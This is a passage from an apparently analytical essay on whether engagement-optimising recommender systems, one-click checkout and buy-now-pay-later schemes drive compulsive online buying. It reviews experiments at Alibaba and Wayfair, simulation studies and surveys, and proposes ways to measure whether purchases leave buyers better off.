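T's rising probability is a simple case of preference shift, a change in what a person wants caused by what the system showed them. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) propose a way to predict such shifts before a company deploys a new recommender, and to train it to avoid them.

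The researchers first train a model on records of what earlier recommenders showed people and what those people chose. The model estimates what a person will want next from their history. To test a new recommender, the researchers let it make an offer to the modelled user, draw a choice from the model, and add that choice to the history. They repeat these steps to forecast how the person's preferences would develop.

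Deciding which changes are bad is harder. Carroll and colleagues avoid defining them, and instead name two reference points that they consider fairly safe. One is what the person wanted at the start. The other is what the person would have come to want if the recommender had made its offers at random, which they call the "natural" shift. They then value the items a person chose in three ways: by the preferences the person has under the recommender, by the initial preferences and by the natural ones. If the first value is high and the other two are low, the person likes the items mainly because the system changed them. The penalised objective is

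engagement + ν₁ × value under initial preferences + ν₂ × value under natural preferences

where the weights ν₁ and ν₂ set how much the reference points count.

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, with 10,000 past interaction sequences of ten steps each. They gave all three terms equal weight. When they had full knowledge of how the simulated users' preferences change, the results were as follows:

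| Recommender | Engagement | Value under initial preferences | Value under natural preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system achieved the highest engagement by moving users towards things they would originally have valued at about zero. The penalty largely prevented this. Carroll and colleagues describe the resulting loss of engagement as slight, but it was about 30%. The penalty also worked when they trained the system only on their learned model of users, where the three values added up to 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it.

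The researchers built the simulated world so that a long-horizon system would benefit from changing people, and they say that not every real setting will be like this. The random reference point would also be awkward for a large shop, since people don't shop by looking at a random handful of its products.

The penalty's effect also depends on its weight, ν. To apply this roughly to U and T, let the probability of purchase stand for how much the shopper wants an item. Valued by the shopper's initial preferences, 20 weeks of T are worth 20 × 0.10 = 2.0, and 20 weeks of U are worth 3.0. With a penalty based on those preferences alone, T scores 4.9 + 2.0ν and U scores 3.0 + 3.0ν. At equal weight (ν = 1), T still scores higher, 6.9 to 6.0. The system switches to U only when ν is above 1.9.

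The penalty also does not distinguish between good and bad changes. If someone buys a first pan, starts to enjoy cooking and then wants better knives, their preferences have shifted, but few people would want a shop to prevent that. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) examines eight ways to define the right objective for people whose preferences change, and suggests that there may be no definitive answer to what is best for them.

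### Two models of compulsive media use

Two recent models put a habit-forming user and a recommender together. Both are about media and not shopping.

Livella and colleagues simulated social media users who, like the agents of Ognibene and colleagues, combine a habit system with a planning system. A short visit does little harm, but it can turn into a long session with bad after-effects. The ordinary recommender had two modules that both tried to maximise engagement. In the alternative, one module gained a point when the user accepted a recommendation and lost one when the user refused. The other gained a point when the user stayed away from content and lost one for prolonged use. They ran 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each type of user.

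With the ordinary recommender, users who found most content addictive usually became addicted, meaning they chose short-term rewards too often. Users who found most content non-addictive gradually left the platform. Few users of either kind settled into moderate use. Adding the second module reduced addiction, but many users eventually quit, which a company is unlikely to want. The best results came when both modules learned from every interaction. Addiction then fell substantially and moderate use became more stable, even with 16 kinds of content instead of 4.

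Bolis, Livella and colleagues (2025) ran 900 simulations per setting with an earlier version of the model in *Balancing Benefits and Risks*. The recommender reliably identified which of four kinds of content a simulated user found most rewarding. Far more simulated users became addicted when the researchers hid the healthy alternative. A shopper who can't see what else the money could have done for them may be in a similar position.

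The second model uses real data. Xu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory*, adapted the idea of consumption capital to short videos. They fitted the equation

appeal of a video = a × C − ½b × C² + w × C × T

where C depends on how long the user watches the current video, and T on how long they watched earlier videos in the same session. The b term stands for getting tired of watching. If w is positive, earlier watching makes the current video more appealing, and Xu and colleagues treat this as the sign of addiction.

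Xu and colleagues found a positive w in both of their main datasets. One contained about a million interactions from 10,000 volunteers. The other came from 1,411 users of the Chinese app Kuaishou, who had seen nearly all of 3,327 videos. The appeal of watching rose for 6.7 minutes in the first dataset and 4.9 minutes in the second, then declined. The researchers also trained a language model to imitate these users. When they showed it a more varied selection of videos, the appeal peaked at about 2.3 minutes instead of 6.7, and w became negative.

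This is weaker evidence of addiction than the paper's title suggests. A positive w means people get drawn in for a few minutes, which also happens with a good novel. The researchers measured appeal by predicted clicks and the share of each video watched, so they took behaviour as a sign of benefit, the assumption Kleinberg and colleagues warn against. They found the benefit of variety in a simulated user, which they had trained with their own addiction equation as the reward. They also point out that platforms could use the same simulator to keep adults watching longer without tiring them.

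For comparison, they applied the same method to 26 million records of advertisements shown to 1.14 million Taobao users over eight days, and found almost no addictive pattern. This result, their most useful for shops, counts against the idea that browsing a shop draws people in as short videos do. But the data recorded clicks on advertisements, not purchases, and eight days is too short to detect a habit that builds over weeks, as T's does.

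### What would have to hold for shopping

Buying something takes money, often involves a wait for delivery and leaves an item to store, whereas watching another video takes only time and starts at once. The media results would apply to shopping only if the loop continued despite these obstacles.

The most obvious limit on this loop of recommendations and purchases is the shopper's money. *Consumer Autonomy or Illusion?* (Nokhiz and Ruwanpathirana, 2025) models consumers who cannot borrow. It proves that a consumer whose income always covers a fixed set of expenses, and who plans the rest sensibly, never runs out of money. It also describes a case in which impulse buyers are almost certain to be ruined, but the proof assumes that necessities alone cost more than the consumer earns, so impulse buying can only speed up the ruin. Neither result involves a recommender that learns. A firm budget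 could stop the loop early, but credit weakens this protection because people can keep buying before they have to pay.

Satiation is another obstacle. Someone who owns a good pan has less reason to buy a second one, so T is more likely to be a category that always offers something new, such as clothes, cosmetics or cheap gadgets, than a single durable product. The delay before delivery would also weaken the loop, since a reward that arrives three days after the order does little to reinforce a habit. The delay would matter less if placing the order became rewarding in itself, which is possible because the reward prediction error can move from a reward to a cue that predicts it.

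Shoppers who regret a purchase on reflection can return it, whereas viewers can't take back the time they spent on a video. Returns protect the shopper directly, and they also change what the system learns if the shop subtracts them from sales. In the 20-week example, U would overtake T if shoppers returned more than about 39% of their T purchases and none of their U purchases. T keeps its lead if the shop counts orders and ignores returns.

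### When the loop does not form

Even where money, satiation, delivery and returns do not stop it, the loop fails under any of these conditions:

- The system does not respond to the change in the shopper, for example because it shows everyone the same products. People can still form habits on their own, but the system does not strengthen them.
- Buying has no lasting effect on desire. If T's gain wore off before the next weekly showing, its probability would stay at 0.10.
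- The useful product stays ahead anyway. If T's probability levelled off at 0.15 or below, no horizon would favour it.
- The horizon is short, and no promotion or experiment ever shows T often enough to push it past U.
- Shoppers notice the change and cut back. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models social media users who do this to limit how far a platform shifts their opinions. The platform in the model would prefer them to stay passive.
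- Shoppers leave early enough, and the system takes this into account. In the 20-week example, showing T every week sells less than U if the shopper gives up on the shop within 13 weeks. If the shopper stays for 14 weeks and then never returns, T still wins by 3.1 purchases to 3.0.

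## What evidence from real shops shows

Online shops routinely test changes on randomly chosen customers, and a few have published experiments in which they switched off personalised recommendations for some shoppers. Because shoppers are assigned at random, these experiments can isolate the effect of recommendations on purchases, which ordinary sales records cannot.

### Switching personalisation off

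The Chinese company Alibaba ran such an experiment on an ordinary day in summer 2019, with 555,800 customers who visited its homepage. Tianshu Sun and colleagues report the results in *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce*, and Sun's business school, USC Marshall (2023), published a summary under the same title. For half the customers, the homepage algorithm could not use personal data such as past clicks and purchases, so it showed generally popular products. In both groups, the algorithm's objective was to match customers with products they would want.

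When recommendations were made without personal data, the share of recommended products that people clicked fell from 4.5% to 1.1%. Average sales from the homepage feed fell from 1.363 to 0.257 per customer, which USC Marshall describes as an 81% decline in purchases.

That figure covers only the homepage feed. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *How Recommendation Affects Customer Search*, analysed the same experiment and found that customers shown less relevant recommendations searched more. Their purchases through search rose by 6.4%, which made up for 53% of the lost homepage sales. If the 6.4% refers to sales value, search sales started at about 9.1 per customer, and total sales across the two channels fell by only about 5%.

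Yuan and colleagues also found signs that recommendations create demand. Without personal data, the feed filled up with goods that appeal to almost everyone, such as pillows, tableware and bin bags. Customers saw about 300% more products from the grocery and furniture categories, and then browsed 20% more of these products in search. Even customers who had mostly clicked on other categories in the previous 30 days browsed more of them. Their search terms also became more generic, as if they wanted a cushion but had no particular one in mind. This supports the first step of the loop, in which seeing a product makes someone more likely to want it. But the feed was not personalised, so switching personalisation off would not remove the effect.

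*Balancing User Privacy and Personalization* (Korganbekova and Zuber, 2024) reports that the experiment ran for only seven hours. In that time, the researchers recorded browsing, clicks and purchases, but not whether anyone regretted a purchase or developed a habit. Yuan and colleagues themselves warn against applying the results to longer periods.

Korganbekova and Zuber report a much longer experiment at Wayfair, a US online retailer of furniture and home goods where Zuber worked. From January 2020 to December 2021, 9 million customers saw either personalised product rankings or a list of bestsellers. Among the 635,267 who looked at dining chairs, personalisation raised revenue per customer by 2.1% and the number of purchases by 2.4%.

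Customers in the personalised group were also more likely to buy again in the same category. The groups did not clearly differ after a week, but over periods of 30 to 500 days the increase was between 2.2% and 3.9%. Korganbekova and Zuber take this as a sign of satisfaction, because people often try one or two chairs before buying the rest of the set. That is plausible for chairs, but they found similar results across all product categories, and in other categories repeat purchases could equally come from a growing habit.

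They also report that personalisation cut returns by 10%, which would be better evidence of satisfaction. However, this applies only to customers in the personalised group who bought a product the algorithm had personalised for them. When those customers bought other products, they returned them about as often as the bestseller group did. Customers chose whether to buy a personalised product, so the comparison is no longer randomised and may not be fair.

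*Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, by Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov, estimates the benefit to shoppers directly. It uses a randomised experiment in which a large online retailer introduced personalised rankings. Shoppers who saw these rankings searched and bought more than those who saw a list of bestsellers. The researchers then built a model of how people search and used it to infer what the retailer's algorithm was optimising. The algorithm gave some weight to profit, but personalised rankings still substantially raised consumer surplus, which is what a product is worth to the buyer minus the price paid. The researchers suggest that retailers may have a reason to serve customers well to keep them.

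This is good evidence against the idea that personalisation mainly pushes overpriced goods. It is weaker evidence about regret, because the researchers inferred what products were worth from people's searches and purchases, which reflect decision utility rather than experienced utility.

*Economic Benefits of Product Recommendations to Consumers* (Wan, Kumar and Li, 2020) reports another randomised experiment, which measured what shoppers saved at a US clothing retailer. Each extra product page viewed because of a recommendation raised the chance of a purchase by 15% and lowered the price paid by $1.59. Wan and colleagues estimated the total gain at $56,631, or 3.8% of sales. Two-thirds went to the retailer as extra revenue and one-third to customers as lower prices. A lower price benefits someone who had already decided to buy a shirt. For someone who would otherwise have bought nothing,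 the gain depends on whether they were later glad to have the shirt, which we can't tell from the price.

### One-click checkout

A shop can also raise sales by removing steps between wanting a product and paying for it. *Fewer Clicks, More Purchases* (Unal and Park, 2021) studied a retailer in Asia that introduced one-click checkout in January 2017. Customers who signed up could order without using a shopping cart or re-entering their payment details.

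The retailer did not assign customers to one-click checkout at random, so Unal and Park matched 801 customers who signed up for it with 801 similar customers who did not, using their past purchases, returns, website visits, age and other details. Over the following year, those who signed up spent 17.4% more than their matches. The increase was largest in the first three months, at 29.7%. Lee (2023), reporting on the published version of the study for Phys.org, gives a higher overall figure of 28.5%.

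Matching on past behaviour cannot account for people's plans. Someone who has just moved house expects to shop more, so has a reason to sign up. To reduce this problem, Unal and Park also compared people who signed up early with people who signed up later, and found almost the same increase over three months. The result is therefore less likely to come from a lasting difference between people who sign up and people who don't, but people may still have signed up just when they were about to buy more.

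Unal and Park looked for impulse buying by counting returns, since people often send back things they regret. The number of returns rose by 1.4% and the share of products returned by 0.8%. They conclude that evidence of impulse buying is limited, and that customers bought more because they enjoyed using the site more. They point out that customers visited 18.5% more often and bought from a wider range of categories, but a growing buying habit could produce the same pattern.

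The 1.4% may also understate the change in returns. Unal and Park added 1 to outcomes before taking logarithms, because many customers bought nothing in a given month. Adding 1 has little effect on large numbers, but it makes percentage changes look much smaller when the numbers are usually zero. Suppose a customer returned one product in 5% of months and none in the others. If Unal and Park treated returns like their other outcomes, a reported rise of 1.4% would mean a return in 7% of months, or 40% more returns. The returns figure is therefore not directly comparable with the 17.4% for spending.

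Even an accurate count of returns would miss people who regret a purchase but keep it.

One-click checkout had a larger effect on people who had bought less before than on those who already bought often and spent a lot. If compulsive buyers are mostly in the second group, one-click checkout may have added less to their spending than to other people's, but the study did not measure compulsive buying.

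### Buy now, pay later

Buy now, pay later lets shoppers defer a payment or split it into interest-free instalments. Berg, Burg and colleagues (2025), in *The economics of “Buy Now, Pay Later”*, find that it raises sales by 20%, mainly because customers with poor credit buy more. They explain that the seller subsidises the loan, which in effect gives these customers a discount.

If that explanation is right, many of the extra purchases may be good for the buyer. Someone whose washing machine breaks can replace it now and pay over the next few months. Guttman-Kenney (2024), discussing related research on impulse shopping, notes that spreading the cost of a large, unexpected setback may prevent financial distress. But sales would also rise if people gave less thought to a price because they did not have to pay it yet.

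Berg and colleagues found that, for merchants, the benefits of offering these loans clearly outweigh the costs. But a merchant's costs are a poor guide to the borrower's, because a customer who overdraws a bank account to make the last instalment has still paid the merchant in full.

In *Understanding Consumer Demand for “Buy Now, Pay Later”* (2025), Aidala, Koşar and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York used a large survey to estimate how much people would pay to have the option of paying later. The average was negative, so people would on balance rather not have it. They contrast this with the preferences of younger, poorer and less creditworthy people. The option therefore seems to matter most to people who can least afford a financial mistake.

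The evidence on debt is less direct. *Swipe, Click, Regret* (2025), an opinion article about online shopping, cites a 2024 study by deHaan and colleagues, among others, as showing that buy now, pay later leads to overdrafts and debt, especially for people on low incomes. If so, it causes harm that doesn't appear in sales figures. But cause and effect are hard to establish here, because people who are running out of money have more reason to defer a payment. A convincing study would need to compare people whose finances were equally bad before some of them were offered the loan.

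### Live selling, countdowns and reward games

Critics say that shops also encourage impulse buying with live-stream selling, countdown clocks and games that offer rewards. *Swipe, Click, Regret* argues this about countdowns, low-stock warnings and games, but presents no data of its own. It says that its proposed remedies, such as a pause before a one-click loan, still need trials.

Each of these features could raise sales in ways that are harmless or even useful. A live presenter can show better than photographs how a coat hangs or how loud a blender is. A reward game may give a regular customer money off something they buy every month. Some people who see a countdown buy today what they would have bought on Saturday.

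The length of a test therefore matters a lot. Suppose 12 out of 100 shoppers who see a countdown buy a pan that day, and 8 out of 100 who don't see it do the same. A one-day test would show 50% more sales with the countdown. If another 4 people in the second group buy the pan over the following week, and nobody else in the first group does, the countdown led to no extra purchases. If the gap remains, the shop has sold more pans, but it still needs to ask the buyers whether they are glad they bought one.

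### Surveys on AI and impulse buying

Many surveys report a correlation between AI recommendations and impulse buying. In a typical one, online shoppers rate how much they agree with statements such as "the recommendations suit my taste" and "I often buy things without planning to". The researchers then fit a statistical model in which recommendations lead to impulse buying. *Swipe, Click, Regret* cites similar surveys that link buy now, pay later to impulse buying and poor self-control among younger people.

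The researchers assumed in their model that recommendations lead to impulse buying. If each person answers only once, a model in which impulse buying affects recommendations would usually fit the data just as well. People who buy on impulse give the shop more data about their tastes, so its recommendations may suit them better.

Something else, such as time spent in shopping apps, may also cause both recommendation use and impulse buying. In a hypothetical survey, 100 people spend a lot of time in shopping apps and 100 spend little. In the first group, 80 use the recommendations and half of the group buys on impulse each month. In the second, 20 use them and a tenth of the group buys on impulse. Within each group, people who use the recommendations are just as likely to buy on impulse as people who ignore them. Overall, though, 42% of those who use recommendations buy on impulse, compared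 with 18% of those who do not. The recommendations appear to more than double impulse buying, although in this example they have no effect. Surveying 20,000 people would reduce the margin of error but would not correct this mistake.

Researchers can adjust for time spent in apps if they have measured it well, but boredom, low mood or a recent pay rise could create the same problem. Each person also answers both sets of questions in one sitting, so someone who tends to agree with statements, or who feels guilty about a recent order, may give high ratings on both.

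Recruitment can also bias survey results. People who volunteer for a survey on online shopping are probably more interested in it than most, and people ashamed of their spending may not take part. The results can therefore misstate how common impulse buying is and make its link with recommendations look stronger or weaker than it is in the population.

Surveying the same people several times would help to show whether impulse buying or the use of AI recommendations came first. If people began buying on impulse only after they started using a shop's AI recommendations, the reverse explanation would be less likely. But a stressful month could still lead someone to browse more and then buy more. The field studies above followed people for up to 500 days at Wayfair and a year at Unal and Park's retailer, but they tracked only orders and returns.

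Surveys measure how people feel about what they bought, which shops' records leave out. They would be far more useful as part of a randomised experiment.

### What an average can hide

The usual estimate is that about 5% of adults buy compulsively. An effect on so small a group can be hard to see in an average. At Wayfair, personalisation raised spending by 2.1% per customer among people looking at dining chairs. The average would be the same whether every customer spent 2.1% more, or 95% of them spent 1% more and the other 5% spent 23% more.

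An overall gain can also hide losses. If recommendations leave 95 people better off by 1 each and 5 people worse off by 10 each, the total is still a gain of 45. Summarising the research by Donnelly and colleagues in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, Uğurel and Yabe (2026) note that the welfare gains were unevenly spread. This does not mean compulsive buyers lost out, but it makes the average a poor guide to what happened to them.

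Besides the average effect, Unal and Park estimated a separate effect for each customer, ranging from almost nothing to 30%. They based these estimates on purchase history, age and similar details, which cannot distinguish compulsive buyers from other heavy buyers. Telling them apart would require asking customers about loss of control, distress and debt.

### An experiment on the objective itself

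None of these experiments both varied what a recommender maximises and measured compulsive buying. In September 2025, *Swipe, Click, Regret* still listed the long-term effects of AI personalisation on compulsive buying as a subject for future research.

Shops already compare ranking scores, as Digitec Galaxus did. PPC Land, a trade publication, reports a 41-day test at Alibaba that compared a new ranking score with one based on predicted clicks, purchases and order value. Both companies judged the results by sales, without measuring what happened to the buyers.

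To fill the gap, a large shop could invite customers to take part in a study lasting a year. Before it began, they would complete a standard questionnaire on compulsive buying. The shop would then assign them at random to one of three rankings:

- a purchase objective, such as expected revenue;
- an objective that also counts how much buyers are likely to value each product months later;
- a plain list of bestsellers, to show how much of any effect comes from personalisation.

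Each personalised ranking would need its own prediction model, trained only on its own group's purchases. Otherwise, a habit that one ranking created would affect what the other group saw. The shop would also have to keep the rankings in place for months, because a habit may take that long to form.

Participants would repeat the questionnaire after six months and a year, and clinicians would interview those with high scores. With participants' consent, researchers would also look at bank records, because someone who spends less in one shop may spend more in another. They would report results separately for people who had a problem at the start and people who developed one later.

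The volunteers would not be typical of all customers. But each would see a randomly assigned ranking, so a difference between the groups would still show that the ranking affected those who took part, which a one-off survey cannot show.

The number of people needed is large for a psychology study but small for an online shop. If 5% of one group and 6% of another would score above the questionnaire's cut-off after a year, researchers would need about 8,100 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. If the second figure were 5.5%, they would need about 31,000 in each. Alibaba's experiment included 555,800 people and Wayfair's 9 million.

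Uğurel and Yabe, who simulated travel recommendations instead of testing them on people, say that randomly withholding recommendations at scale raises ethical and commercial concerns, but Alibaba and Wayfair have done it. If a study took place in a shop that already ranks products by expected sales, the group with the purchase objective would see the same products as it would without the study. But the researchers would learn which participants were getting into serious trouble, and would have to offer them help. They would also have to agree in advance on how much harm would end the study early.

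## Measuring whether a purchase left the buyer better off

The proposed experiment requires an estimate of how much a buyer gained from a purchase, which no shop's order log contains. Researchers have several ways to make this estimate, which differ mainly in how soon they give a result and which regrets they miss.

The gain also depends on what the purchase is compared with. Uğurel and Yabe, who study recommended outings and not products, test both whether an outing beats staying at home and how far it falls short of the best outing available. The durable pan in the earlier example costs 40 and is worth 55 to its buyer, a gain of 15 over buying nothing. But if the buyer would otherwise have found a pan that gave a gain of 18, the recommendation left them worse off by 3. Questions about a single purchase usually measure the gain over buying nothing, and a control group is needed to measure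 the gain over what the buyer would otherwise have bought.

### Willingness to pay

Consumer surplus is the quickest measure. Economists estimate it from how many people buy a product at different prices, or by asking people what they would pay. The result is in money, so they can compare the surplus from a pan with the surplus from a coat.

The main weakness of consumer surplus is that it reflects decision utility, which can change with the buyer's mood. Psychologists have found that sad people will pay more for the same object than people in a neutral mood, a result that *The misery-is-not-miserly effect revisited* replicated. Suppose a shopper normally values a mug at 25 but would pay 30 when sad. At a price of 20, sadness doubles the measured surplus from 5 to 10.

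Willingness to pay also depends on income. A rich shopper may offer 200 for a coat and a poor shopper only 60, even if the poor shopper is colder. A system that maximised total surplus would prioritise the rich shopper.

### Correcting for temptation

Economists can correct surplus for internalities, the harm people do to their later selves. Suppose a shopper buys gadgets at 20 each. At the moment of buying, the first seems worth 33 and each further one 2 less than the one before. The shopper buys seven, for an apparent surplus of 49. Planning calmly in advance, the shopper would value every gadget at 8 less and buy only three. By that standard, the seven gadgets have a surplus of −7, while three would have had +9.

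The difficulty is finding the 8. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song did this for social media in *Digital Addiction* (2021), with about 2,000 American adults who installed an app that recorded their phone use. They paid people in one randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, which shows how strongly people respond to a price. People in another random group could set daily limits that took effect the next day and were mostly impossible to override. Without being paid to, 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them to the end. The group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, which suggests how much use they would have ruled out in advance.

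A rough calculation converts this into money. If 56 minutes corresponds to $2.50 an hour, 22 minutes corresponds to about $0.98 an hour. The loss rises from near zero for the first unwanted minutes to that rate for the last, so the average is half of it. Over three weeks, the loss is ½ × $0.98 × 22/60 hours × 21 days, or about $3.80 per person. Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) give $4.62 in *Digital addiction*, a policy brief on the same experiment. They use a fuller model that includes habit formation, and with it they attribute 31% of social media use to self-control problems.

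They stress that overuse does not mean people would be better off without the product. In the gadget example, the shopper would be worse off giving up all seven gadgets if the first were worth enough.

A shop could copy the design by offering randomly chosen customers a spending limit that they cannot lift until the next day. The effect would probably be smaller than in the phone study, where the researchers guided participants through setting limits that matched their ideal use. The result would also be an average, which could hide large differences between customers. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of the phone users and more than 100 minutes for 13%.

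### What happens to the product

Returns are easy to count and arrive within weeks, but they miss the regretted items that people keep. They can also overstate regret. Someone who orders a coat in three sizes and sends two back has had a good experience, but their return rate is two-thirds.

Use is closer to what matters. A dress that still has its tags on after six months was probably a mistake. Shops can observe use for e-books, games and connected devices, but would have to ask the buyer about a pan. Use is also a poor guide for some goods. A smoke alarm is a good purchase even if it never goes off, and a game may be a bad one if the buyer plays it until four every morning.

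### Asking buyers later

The shop can ask buyers, "Knowing what you know now, would you still have bought it at that price?" The usual question, "Would you buy this again?", can mislead because someone who is delighted with a pan may not want a second one.

The best evidence that such answers track wellbeing comes from *How spending decisions shape happiness in everyday life* (Stenlund, Guo and colleagues, 2024), which analysed the spending of 200 people in seven countries who each received $10,000 in an experiment and had three months to spend it. At the end of each month, they listed their purchases and rated how happy each one made them. People who gave their purchases higher ratings also had larger gains in overall wellbeing at three and six months. At three months, wellbeing had risen by 0.78 points in the fifth of participants who were happiest with their purchases, and by 0.31 in the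 fifth who were least happy. The gap of 0.47 is about the same as the effect of receiving the $10,000 (0.44).

Stenlund and colleagues controlled for wellbeing at the start, but people whose lives were improving for other reasons may still have rated their purchases more highly. Response rates were 86% or higher, but participants had been given $10,000, and a shop will struggle to match those rates without such a gift. The customers who do answer may be unusually pleased or angry, and people tend to defend choices they have already made.

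### Mood and life satisfaction

Mood questions measure how happy, sad or tense someone feels now, and can detect effects within minutes. But some people shop compulsively to feel better, and a system that maximised mood at checkout could reward the very purchases that harm them.

But shopping can bring real relief. Rick, Pereira and Burson published experiments on "retail therapy" in 2014. *Emotion-linked shopping in digital media environments* (2026), a review, concludes that choosing products reduces lingering sadness more than comparable activities without a choice. Choosing probably helps because it restores a sense of control. The review claims only a short-term effect of choosing and does not treat buying as therapy. Still, someone who picks out a cheap scarf after a bad day may be better off, so a shop cannot assume that fewer purchases mean happier customers.

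Life satisfaction questions ask people to judge their lives as a whole. The answers reflect almost everything that matters, but a pan has very little influence on them. If wellbeing rose in proportion to money, then on Stenlund's figures a $40 purchase would add about 0.002 points. If one point equals one standard deviation (a measure of how much people typically differ), a trial would need roughly five million people in each group to detect that effect. Even the people whom Allcott and colleagues paid to cut their phone use by nearly an hour a day reported no significant change in life satisfaction. The measure therefore suits comparing whole rankings over a year better than scoring individual products.

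### Signs of harm

Debt, secret purchases and bouts of ordering at night are warning signs that satisfaction surveys can miss. Each can also have an innocent explanation. For example, the buyer may work night shifts or be hiding a birthday present.

False alarms would be common even with a good detector. Suppose 5% of customers buy compulsively, and a detector catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 10% of everyone else. Among 1,000 customers, it would flag 40 compulsive buyers and 95 others, so about 70% of the people it flagged would not be compulsive buyers.

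Questionnaires are more direct, but they don't show what caused the trouble. Scores on *The Bergen Shopping Addiction Scale*, a brief screening test, rise with symptoms of depression and anxiety. People may shop to escape these feelings, or excessive shopping may cause them.

| Measure | Delay | Cost | Main bias | Ease of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer surplus | None | Low | Follows impulse, mood and income | Easy: heighten the urge to buy |
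| Corrected surplus | Weeks to months | High; needs an experiment | Treats advance plans as the true preference | Hard if outsiders run the experiment |
| Returns | Days to weeks | Very low | Misses regretted items that people keep | Easy: make returning a nuisance |
| Actual use | Weeks to months | Low for digital goods, otherwise high | Confuses heavy use with benefit | Moderate: send reminders to use it |
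| Delayed question | One to six months | Low per answer | Depends on who answers; people defend their choices | Moderate: choose the wording and timing |
| Momentary mood | Minutes | Moderate | Rewards brief relief | Easy: ask just after checkout |
| Life satisfaction | Months | High; needs huge samples | Reflects everything else in life | Hard, since so little moves it |
| Signs of harm | Months to years | High; needs sensitive data | Produces many false alarms | Moderate: leave the debt with an outside lender |

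For most products, the best single measure seems to be a well-worded question asked some time after the purchase. A shop would still need to track signs of harm, because a small group of buyers in serious trouble would barely change the average answer.

### Which purchases make people happier

A shop that cannot question every buyer might rely on research into which purchases people are glad they made. The best-known finding is that experiences bring more happiness than possessions. Van Boven and Gilovich (2003), in *To Do or to Have*, asked 97 students about a recent purchase of more than $100. Those who described an experience rated their happiness with it at 7.51 out of 9 on average, against 6.62 for those who described a possession, a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations. In a telephone survey of 1,279 Americans, 57% said an experience they had bought made them happier than a possession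 had, and 34% said the reverse. Among people with the lowest incomes, the two answers were equally common.

Later research supports a smaller effect. *Re-examining the Experiential Advantage in Consumption* (Weingarten and Goodman, 2021) combined 141 studies and found an average advantage for experiences over possessions of 0.38 standard deviations. About a third of that may come from publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish positive results. At 0.38, a randomly chosen experience would beat a randomly chosen possession about 61% of the time. Removing that third lowers the figure to about 57%, which is little help in scoring a single product. The advantage is also smaller for solitary experiences and for poorer people. A preregistered replication with 743 participants, listed in FORRT's *I am what I do, not what I have*, confirmed that people see experiences as more central to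 who they are, but it did not test happiness.

The original surveys also asked only about purchases that people had made in order to be happier. They say nothing about household refills.

Personality may matter more than the type of product. Matz, Gladstone and Stillwell (2016), in *Money Buys Happiness When Spending Fits Our Personality*, matched personality tests from 625 customers of a British bank with 76,863 of their transactions. Separate raters judged the personality of each spending category, rating books as introverted and pubs as extraverted, for example. Customers whose spending fitted their personality were slightly more satisfied with life, but the link fell just short of statistical significance once the researchers also controlled for the personality of the customers and of their purchases.

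They then gave 79 students a £7 voucher for either a bookshop or a bar. Introverts were clearly happier with the bookshop, but extraverts showed no preference. The experiment supports matching for introverts and books, but little else. The World Database of Happiness, a research archive, excludes the study from its findings for having "no valid measure of happiness", although Matz and colleagues used standard questionnaires on mood and life satisfaction. Researchers evidently disagree about what counts as a valid measure.

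*Money can buy happiness if you spend it on time-saving luxuries* (UBC News, 2017) describes surveys of more than 6,000 people in four countries. Those who bought time by paying others to do tasks they disliked, such as cleaning, reported being happier. In a related experiment by Ashley Whillans and colleagues, 60 working adults in Vancouver spent $40 on saving time one weekend and $40 on a material purchase on another. They were in a better mood after saving time. Yet only 2% of 98 working adults said they would spend a $40 windfall on saving time, according to *Using money to buy time linked to increased happiness* (Medical Xpress, 2017). If the mood results are right, people often don't choose the purchase that would make them feel better.

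Larger studies have been less encouraging. Lok and Dunn (2022), in *Are the benefits of prosocial spending and buying time moderated by age*, surveyed 15,545 Americans, most of whom lived pay cheque to pay cheque. People who had bought time were only 0.10 standard deviations happier than those who had not, and the difference was not significant within any income bracket. People who had given to charity were 0.21 standard deviations happier than those who had not. Neither result shows that the spending caused the difference.

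*Alleviating time poverty among the working poor* (Whillans and West, 2022) reports a randomised trial with 1,070 working mothers in Kibera, a poor settlement in Nairobi. For three weeks, some received vouchers for cooking or cleaning services, some received the same value in cash, and some received nothing. The vouchers greatly reduced the burden of housework, but by the end wellbeing had risen about equally in all three groups. A shop that surveyed only its own customers, before and after, would have attributed the whole improvement to the vouchers.

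### Whose judgement counts

Some measures conflict because they assume different views of what makes a life go well, and better data would not settle which view is right. Philosophers usually distinguish three views. The first is that people are better off when they get what they want. The second is that their wellbeing depends on how they feel. The third is that some things, such as knowledge, health and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them.

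These views can rank the same purchases differently. A headstone for a parent may fulfil a deep wish without bringing any pleasure. Someone may happily spend every evening playing a game that, on the third view, adds little to their life. Willingness to pay is a suitable measure for the first view, and mood for the second. A shop that promoted textbooks over games regardless of demand would be relying on the third.

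Each view also has a familiar problem. People's wants conflict, as when someone wants a gadget tonight but on Monday wishes they hadn't bought it. Measuring only feelings leaves out other things people care about, and can favour an easy life over a worthwhile one. Someone has to write the list of objective goods, and customers may reasonably ask why that should be a retailer.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) face the same choice for chatbots in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being*, and decline to commit to one theory. They argue only that immediate satisfaction is an incomplete guide, and propose measuring delayed outcomes such as regret and progress towards a person's goals. Shops could do the same, since all three views give some weight to whether people later regret what they bought.

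### The charge of paternalism

Critics can object that a shop should not decide what is good for its customers. Adults are entitled to buy a gadget they will probably regret. They also have information that no model has, such as that an ugly lamp looks like their grandmother's. A shop that steered everyone from possessions to experiences would fail the 34% of Americans who got more happiness from a possession, and it would be wrong most often about poor people.

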